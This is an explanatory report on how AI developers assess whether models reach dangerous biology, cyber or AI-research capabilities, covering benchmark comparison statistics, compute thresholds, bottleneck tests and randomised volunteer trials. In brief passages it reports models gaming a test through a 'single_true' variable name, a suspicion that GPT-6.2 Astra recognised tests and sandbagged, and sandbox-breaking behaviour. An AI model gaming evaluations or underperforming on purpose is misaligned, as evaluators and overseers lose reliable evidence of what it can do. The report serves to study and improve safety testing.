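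Under the argument from reused safeguards, a new model with the same scores as an older one must also have the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is only for members of trusted access programmes, because its safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A new model that matched them on every test could rely on Fable's clearance for general release only if it also had Fable's safeguards.

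### Making the comparison fair

The company first chooses a reference model, which should be one it has already assessed in depth for the risk in question. This is because the comparison applies the earlier conclusion to the new model, including any mistakes.

The next step is to choose the tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that track broader abilities, still separate strong models from stronger ones, and give stable results when testers reword the questions. Common choices in 2025 included LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers may start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores approach a level of concern.

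Testers then run both models on the tests under the same conditions, with the same style of prompt and the same tools. They repeat the runs with varied prompts because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

The two models also need the same computing budget for each task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks and found that tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If the new model gets a lower cap than the old one, it may look weaker on the long tasks where it has improved most. A low cap for both models can also hide the improvement.

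The company must also check for contamination, which means that a model saw test questions or answers during training. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity because, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* points out, many hacking tests use publicly explained software flaws, so a model may be repeating something it has read. Contamination is more dangerous when only the old model has seen the answers, because the new model then looks weaker by comparison and may pass. If only the new model has seen them, it looks too capable and the company does some unnecessary testing.

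Refusals can also make a new model look less capable than it is. Suppose a new model refuses 40 of 200 questions and answers 112 of the other 160 correctly. If the company counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 56 per cent, just below an old model with 58. On the questions it attempted, it scored 70 per cent. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, so neither figure is reliable, and the company should repeat the test with a version that refuses less. A low score may also come from deliberate underperformance, which is harder to detect.

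### What a four-point difference means

Suppose the company has done all this, and the old model answers 58 per cent of 200 questions correctly and the new one 62 per cent. The new model scored 4 percentage points higher, but a different set of 200 questions would have given somewhat different scores. If the company treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −6 to +14 percentage points.

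The interval includes zero, so the company could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference". But the interval also includes a gain of 13 points, so that finding would be a poor reason to release the model. To clear the model, the company should decide beforehand how large a gain would matter, and then show that the whole interval lies below that figure. If the company set the limit at 5 points, this model would not be cleared.

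The company can often get a narrower interval from the same data by comparing the answers question by question, because many questions are easy for both models or too hard for both. Suppose both models answer the same 110 questions correctly and miss the same 70. Of the other 20, the new model alone gets 14 right and the old model alone gets 6. The totals are still 124 and 116, or 62 and 58 per cent. But because the models differ on only 20 questions, the standard error falls to √(20 − 8²/200)/200, or about 2.2 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.3 and +8.3.

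The improvement depends on how often the models agree. If they had differed on 60 questions, with the new model right on 34 and the old one right on 26, the interval would run from −3.6 to +11.6.

Even with the narrowest of these intervals, the company cannot clear the model under a 5-point limit, and a real gain looks more likely than before. More questions would help. To get within 2 points either way, the company would need about 4,600 questions if it treated the samples as independent, or about 950 if it paired the answers and the models still differed on a tenth of the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions.

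How the company should proceed depends on how close the model is to a dangerous level of capability. If the model is far below that level, the Frontier Model Forum considers a modest gain acceptable without deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would not put the model near the threshold. If the model is close to it, a gain of a few points on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability. Many developers also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain gain or a certain amount of time, however far from the threshold the model seems to be. The Forum favours testing too many models over too few, since an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed danger.

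### When each model becomes the reference for the next

Small gains can add up if each newly cleared model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a company clears any model whose score is not significantly higher than its predecessor's, and each new model gains 4 percentage points on the 200-question test, so that scores rise from 58 per cent to 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78. If the samples are independent, the company clears all five models, because the test is too short to distinguish a 4-point gain from chance. Comparing the fifth model directly with the original reference would easily reveal the change, a gain of 20 points with an interval from about 11 to 29.

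This is the same problem as risk creep under a marginal-risk baseline, but here it can happen without any competitor and without anyone noticing. Developers can address it by comparing each new model with the original reference as well as with its predecessor. This requires tests that are hard enough for the newest model and still informative about the oldest, and few tests remain useful for that long.

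An index that combines many benchmarks can give comparable scores to two models that haven't taken all the same tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method behind the index that Anthropic uses. The method uses a statistical technique called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, on one scale.

A general index may still hide a jump in one field, so the research group Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, the top downloadable model on that index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

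### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. If an old model scores 96 per cent and a new one 98, the new one might be slightly better or far better, and the test has no harder questions that would show which. Adding questions of the same difficulty would not help. Saturation is especially harmful to relative assessments, because it makes a much stronger model look similar to the older one it is compared with.

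The problem affects more than comparisons. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on what a model can do, and that tests that can show this are becoming scarce. It suggests measuring models on problems nobody has solved.

The AI security company Irregular has tried something similar for hacking. Its benchmark FrontierCyber gives a model a goal on a real system, such as a phone or a database, with the normal defences in place and no planted flaws. This leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but a software update can make a challenge harder, and public disclosure of a flaw can make it easier. Help Net Security explains that scores are comparable only if the systems, rules and date are the same. A company using FrontierCyber for a relative assessment would therefore have to run the old model again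 alongside the new one.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. A benchmark evaluation, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of safety evaluation defines it, should give results that people can compare over time and across models. In practice, companies give their models different tools and score the answers differently. They also use different benchmarks. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list, which it describes as non-comprehensive, of public cyber benchmarks that its members had cited in their model reports:

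| Benchmark | Members that cited it |
|---|---|
| Cybench | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| CTIBench | Amazon |
| CyberMetric | Amazon |
| SECURE | Amazon |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta |
| SecBench | Microsoft |

Seven of the nine benchmarks are listed for only one member. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies, only 6 have a benchmark in common, and Microsoft shares none. The overlap in security testing is even smaller, because SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in software, which is related to hacking but is a different skill. Without it, only Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have a test in common.

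The list gives no scores, so it does not show which of the nine are saturated. A shared benchmark that every top model nearly completes would be of little use for comparing them. For now, a company that wants to use a competitor's model as its reference has to test that model itself.

### Screening by computing power

Companies that train many models need a quick way to decide which ones to assess. Some set a compute cut-off and skip the assessment for models trained with fewer computing operations. They make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators similarly use training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that they update the threshold as the technology changes.

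A prominent figure for training compute is 10^26 operations, which Anthropic called a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, with less than that. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there notes that the wording doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

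A cut-off of 10^26 would therefore have let most of Anthropic's 2026 models skip assessment, including some that were among the most capable in the world. In early 2025, the company had already said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, in a statement relayed by Willison (2025), though it expected later models to be much bigger.

Better algorithms are a large part of the explanation. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 9). Models below a fixed compute cut-off therefore become more capable each year.

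Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, further weakens the link between computing power and ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used less than 10 per cent as much computing power for this stage as GPT-4o used for its initial training. The gain in ability was large for so little added computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5.

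Anthropic's answer is to lower the cut-off to 10^25, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had proposed since June 2026. He said that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI research is accelerating (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He expects the lower cut-off to cover more Claude models than competitors' models because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, though he concedes that it cannot see competitors' data. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that it expects to burden it more than its rivals.

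A lower compute cut-off will also flag more harmless models, but that adds little work if the next step is a quick comparison. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute as a first signal, then comparing the model with a reference model on benchmarks. Companies can also select a model for assessment because it uses a major new algorithm or will lead the next product line.

### Leading indicators during training

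Companies can also track a model during training, using measures the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators. They compare these measures with the pattern from earlier models, and a sharp departure is a reason to investigate at once. An unexpectedly low reading may also need investigation, because the test may be broken.

One such measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity changes smoothly during training, so it is informative before the model can do much on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models on its internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

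METR's analysis of the same data found a clear departure from the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automated research. The cause matters less to an assessment team than the possibility that models may soon gain abilities nobody has prepared a test for. OpenAI acknowledges that the abilities at each level could not be predicted.

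However, perplexity misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.876 but scored only 137. A company that used perplexity alone to decide which models needed testing would have picked GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure once it becomes a limit.

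### New abilities

A model may gain a new ability, such as operating a computer, while its scores on the old tests stay the same or fall. Comparing it with a reference model that lacks the ability can't show how dangerous that ability is. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to ask specialists whether the ability changes what an attacker could achieve.

A model's general scores may not show whether it needs a thorough assessment. A model well behind the frontier may need one if it can take in a new kind of input that would make it more useful in a biology laboratory. Basic computer use or a longer memory for text may need no extra test, even though customers value them, if attackers could already do the same things by other means. The specialists have to work out which obstacles currently stop attackers and whether the new ability would remove any of them.

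## How do companies test for the skills that most attackers lack?

When a company can't clear a model by comparing it with an older one, it can run a bottleneck assessment, in which it looks for a skill that attackers need, that most of them lack and that the model can't supply. In biology, the skill might be troubleshooting failed experiments. The company needs no older model and can run most of the tests without volunteers, but it has to be right about what stops attackers.

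### Why one hard step can stop an attack

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a novice must succeed at all of them. The novice has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 5 per cent chance at the other. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3 per cent. If a model raises the novice's chance at the weak step to 90 per cent, the chance of completing the attack becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, 18 times as high.

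Help with the other steps matters much less. A model that made novices perfect at all four easier steps would raise their overall success rate only to 5 per cent. This limit holds even if the steps are not independent, because nobody can complete an attack more often than they complete its hardest step. If a company can show that its model doesn't help with that step, it hardly needs to measure how much the model helps with the others.

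However, the novice gets only one attempt in this calculation. A novice who can try the weak step ten times has a 40 per cent chance of getting it right at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which raises the chance of completing the attack to 26 per cent without AI. A difficult step is therefore a bottleneck only if failure is expensive, slow or hard to diagnose. This is one reason biology tests concentrate on troubleshooting.

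### How experts turn a bottleneck into a test

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to have experts study past cases and identify which barriers would be worrying if an AI system could overcome them. These barriers differ between attackers, so companies need different tests for each threat model.

In biology, OpenAI hypothesizes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that novices fail largely because they lack laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. For experts who want to create something new, OpenAI expects the obstacles to include coming up with the idea and designing the organism. It brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to refine this list of obstacles.

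The company then needs a proxy, a harmless task that requires the same skill. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down laboratory procedures they had used, add realistic mistakes and describe the failed results. The model has to find and correct each mistake. The procedures are not available online, so the model can't recall them. Another OpenAI test involves viruses that infect bacteria but not people. In cybersecurity, models usually attack copies of software in an isolated environment.

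Finally, the company needs a human baseline to interpret a model's score. Twelve scientists with PhDs took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th percentile, a score of 36.4 per cent. With only 12 people, that figure depends heavily on the scores of the best two or three. The Forum notes that baselines also depend on whether participants may use outside resources, how much time they get and what incentive they have to do well. Experts who work quickly, without the internet and for a flat fee will set a low baseline, which will make a model look more dangerous than it is. SecureBio adds that experts often answer only some of the questions on its tests, so human and model scores may not cover the same material.

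### The argument for clearing a model

A bottleneck assessment clears a model for a given threat scenario if four things are true:

1. The attacker has to complete a particular step.
2. The attacker can't get past that step by other means.
3. The test measures the skill that the step requires.
4. The model fails the test.

A company can clear a model for a scenario if at least one bottleneck remains, but this must be true of every scenario the company considers credible.

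Whether a step is necessary is hard to establish because attackers can change their plans. A skill needed to make one weapon may be irrelevant to another, or the attacker may buy what experts assumed he would have to make. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of new biological threats, where experts agree that coming up with the idea is a bottleneck. A model that is bad at coming up with ideas could still help in untested ways, perhaps by solving laboratory problems for someone who already has one.

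An attacker may also get past the step with other help, such as a skilled accomplice or a different AI model. The Forum concedes that companies typically test one model at a time and can miss what several could do together. Suppose the five-step attack has two weak steps, each with a 5 per cent success rate, so that novices complete it 0.2 per cent of the time. One company's model raises the success rate of one weak step to 90 per cent, and a competitor's model does the same for the other. Novices then complete the attack 3 per cent of the time with either model alone and 59 per cent of the time with both. Each company can still truthfully report that a bottleneck remains when its model is tested alone.

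A test may measure the wrong thing. A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide someone through it, and it can score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test, along with one that scored DNA designs against another AI system's predictions. A model could have done well on the second test by copying the other system's mistakes.

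A model that clearly fails a test may still pass under different conditions. Models perform better with internet access and good tools, and next year's tools may be enough for the model to pass. The Forum therefore suggests that companies leave a margin for better techniques or treat their results as valid for a limited time.

The company also has to decide what counts as failing. Companies often use expert performance as the threshold, and consider a bottleneck intact if novices using the model perform far below it. This assumes that help short of expert level adds little risk, which is doubtful. In the first five-step example, a model that raised novices' success at the weak step from 5 to 30 per cent would leave them far below an expert who succeeds 90 per cent of the time. But they would complete the whole attack 20 per cent of the time, about six times as often as before.

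If a company is 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only 66 per cent sure that the whole argument holds (0.9⁴). If it finds a second bottleneck with equally strong evidence, the chance that at least one of the two arguments holds is 88 per cent. So it is worth testing several bottlenecks, even though one would be enough in theory. The benefit is smaller if the same mistake, such as giving the model poor tools, could affect both arguments.

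### Biology tests and expert scores

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The last column counts every refusal as correct, to give an upper limit on what the model might know.

| Test | Design | Expert line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
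|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on laboratory problems, some with images | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published procedures | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
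| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent on the first test, partly because of its strict scoring. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Astra's score is two and a half times the experts' average. Models passed the experts on this test some time ago. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, a much older Anthropic model.

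Some expert lines are harder to reach than others. A model that scored 25 per cent on the virology test would beat the average virologist but still fall below OpenAI's line. The line for the tacit knowledge test is stricter still, because it combines the answers of several experts, who can correct one another's mistakes. A model as good as one expert might fall below this line but would still give a novice much more help than most novices can get.

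Astra's scores on the tacit knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The model is well below the experts if the company counts refusals as wrong, and above them if it counts refusals as right. Astra correctly answered 86 per cent of the questions it attempted, so the higher score is probably closer to its true ability, unless it refused the hardest questions.

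ProtocolQA, which covers errors in published procedures, was the only one of the four tests on which Astra scored below the experts. Astra beat them on errors in unpublished procedures, which should be harder for a model that learned from published text. If Astra lacked even one necessary skill, that would be enough to conclude that it can't help novices. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion, which seems right because the four tests measure much the same skill in different ways, so one low score is weak evidence that the skill is missing. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as able to help novices, and said that laboratory studies might change this assessment.

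OpenAI has four tests for its higher threshold, which concerns help to experts who want to create something new. In these tests, models predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra's best score was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and OpenAI's cutoff is 0.60. Astra fell short of the cutoff on all four tests.

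These failures are weaker evidence than the table might suggest. No human experts took these tests to set a baseline. OpenAI chose the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. The tasks are also very different from designing a dangerous organism, which is necessary to keep the tests safe.

Biology scores no longer rise steadily. On SecureBio's tests, Astra set a record in virology but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about very rare expert knowledge. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly lower on tests of how well it helps novices, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. If he is right, we can't conclude from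 the low scores that any bottleneck remains.

Anthropic also treats its most capable models as able to help with known weapons. It is harder to judge whether they could help a well-funded team make new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evidence included an exercise in which expert teams wrote reports with the model's help, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

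### Cyber tests

The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks that may indicate whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. Companies should test whether the model does them significantly better than other available resources:

- help to plan an attack, for example by collecting information about a target
- find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, or help someone do so
- write complex malicious software, or help someone do so
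- gain wider access inside a system after breaking in, or help someone do so
- carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help

The Forum advises companies to consider the five tasks together, along with other evidence, and admits that nobody knows which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Not all five are bottlenecks, because planning relies largely on public information and the last task is a complete attack. The list leaves out hiding from defenders, although the Forum's 2025 report mentions tests of that skill.

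The traditional test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security weakness, and the model proves that it broke in by retrieving the flag. The test is easy to score, but testers tell the model what to look for, which a real attacker would have to find out. OpenAI has retired its own set of these exercises because the scores were too high to be informative. The table shows results on some newer tests.

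| Test | Task | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 targets, nearly all of them previously unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22 |
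| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find 1,829 flaws that others have already published | Claude Opus 5.5: 81.3% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 89.6% |

The earlier ExploitBench score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, and the CVE Rediscovery scores come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards, so the Mythos score also shows what Fable could do for an attacker who bypassed its safeguards.

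The companies compare these scores with those of earlier models rather than those of human hackers, so the scores show that models are improving quickly but not whether a model is better than the people an attacker could hire. Human baselines may matter less in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can often do the dangerous task itself, and testers can check whether the attack works.

Anthropic also uses ExploitBench, but the test no longer separates top models, because Mythos 5.2 has nearly reached the maximum score as well. Both companies also use ExploitGym, on which models can still score higher. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 challenges, or 39 per cent. Some of the unsolved challenges are impossible, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

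Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be partly due to memorization. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this version too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

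The strongest evidence comes from tests that measure these skills almost directly. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Such results made it hard to argue that finding new flaws was still a bottleneck, and OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level.

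Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The targets probably differed from those in OpenAI's own tests, and the amount of effort may have differed too. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. If OpenAI had only had Irregular's results, it might have concluded that a bottleneck remained.

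Irregular also tested narrower skills. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent in avoiding detection. If a bottleneck remains, it is most likely evasion, although 52 per cent is far above the 5 per cent step in the example. Evasion is also the skill missing from the Forum's list.

### AI research tests

For AI research, the company's own staff are the natural baseline. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78 per cent), which was still below the level OpenAI considers "High" for self-improvement. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model released by OpenAI to reach that level.

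In another test, NanoGPT, the model must train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on one graphics chip. The score is the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72 per cent, which would cut a 100-minute training run to 28 minutes. Thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra's result as a huge jump. OpenAI warns that success on such a small task doesn't show that a model could design and manage the training of a frontier model.

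Companies are already replacing human baselines with other standards. OpenAI ranks each solution to its set of 72 machine-learning competition problems against solutions that AI systems produced with more computing power. Such a test can show that a model is improving, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could replace an engineer.

In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research. By November, according to information Anthropic gave METR, Mythos 5.2 could solve a clear majority of tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain.

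A bottleneck also works differently in AI research. A novice who lacks a necessary skill may never finish a weapon, but an AI company has engineers who can do whatever the model can't, so the missing skill only slows the work down. If people still have to do a fifth of the work and the model does the rest instantly, research can go up to five times as fast. A company could therefore find that its model lacks a skill and still be close to the acceleration that its threshold describes.

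### When a model passes

A test of a necessary skill is much better at ruling out risk than at showing that it exists. An attack fails if the attacker can't get the skill, but it may still fail for other reasons if a model supplies it. When a model beats virologists on the virology test, its developer can no longer cite a lack of that skill as evidence that the model is safe, but the result does not prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

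The novice would have to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a wrong answer, and carry out the right one by hand. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also calls physical access to laboratories and materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. In cybersecurity, AISI points out that attackers would still need to get into a network and avoid or outpace its defenders (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

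A company whose model passes can look for another bottleneck, run a trial in which people attempt a larger part of the scenario, or add safeguards without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards on this basis for known biological threats. These mainly burden legitimate biologists, whose requests the filters sometimes block. That seems reasonable while the question is open, since with too few safeguards the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. But when a company writes in a system card that it is treating a model as dangerous, it is describing a policy, and hasn't necessarily found that novices can now make weapons.

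OpenAI's newer, harder biology tests can't replace the ones that models have already passed. The newer tests concern experts who want to design something new, and a model that fails them may still give dangerous help to a novice who wants to make something known.

As tests stop ruling risks out, companies rely more on judgement. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that the company decides by "vibes". He asks what biology or cyber result for Mythos 5.2 would have changed Anthropic's mind. The question is fair, because an assessment isn't really a test if no score could have changed its conclusion. Judgement may be unavoidable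 when the evidence is mixed, but a company can still publish the score that would change its decision. OpenAI does this for its biology tests, although it describes these thresholds as indicative.

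## What do trials of a whole attack scenario show?

A threat simulation assessment tests most of an attack at once. For biological weapons, testers compare volunteers who can use a model with volunteers who can't. For cyberattacks, the model usually works alone in a simulated network. In the trials so far, the models of mid-2025 did not measurably help novices finish a long sequence of laboratory work, but the best models of late 2026 can complete simulated network attacks.

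A simulation has a big advantage over a bottleneck assessment because the company doesn't have to know which step stops attackers. If people with the model still fail, it matters little where they failed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a simulation can clear a model by showing either that it is ineffective in realistic conditions, however well it does on narrow tests, or that it helps but the implied increase in risk is small.

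### How a trial with volunteers works

The largest public laboratory trial took place near Boston from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results. The Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

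Organisers first recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model. Active Site found 153 adults through universities, social media and community events, and turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. All participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. A real attacker might know less biology than these participants but be far more determined.

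After all the volunteers had taken the same four-hour course in using language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and 76 to work without them. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, the more ambitious ones might have picked the models, and nobody could have separated the effect of the models from that of ambition.

The measured uplift depends on what the control group was allowed to use. Here the control group had the ordinary internet, including YouTube and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not ask questions there, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI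 occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The volunteers could not be allowed to make a dangerous virus, so they did similar work with a harmless one that gene therapies use as a carrier. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce the virus. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and the volunteers had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

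Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups, so the people who assessed them didn't know who had used a model. The organisers had registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, in advance, so they couldn't try several measures and report the most striking. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group.

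The last step is to calculate the uplift. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The uplift is −1.4 percentage points as a difference, or 0.79 as a ratio. A trial should report both, since either figure alone can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main name for such studies, partly because the word doesn't specify what a study estimates or the direction of the effect.

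### Why the models helped so little

The models may still have made a difference. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Results on the separate tasks look a little more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that having a model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6. More of the people with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

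Even a 1.4-fold increase is much less than the test scores suggested. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gain on computer-based tasks, where novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9).

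The obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Both groups in the Boston trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If this is the whole explanation, better models won't help novices much more than older ones did.

However, much of the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the volunteers' notebooks and conversations. In the DNA task, volunteers had to choose the right pieces before they did any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the handwork was the obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method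 that could have worked, so up to 41 per cent (12 of 29) of those who had a chance of succeeding did so.

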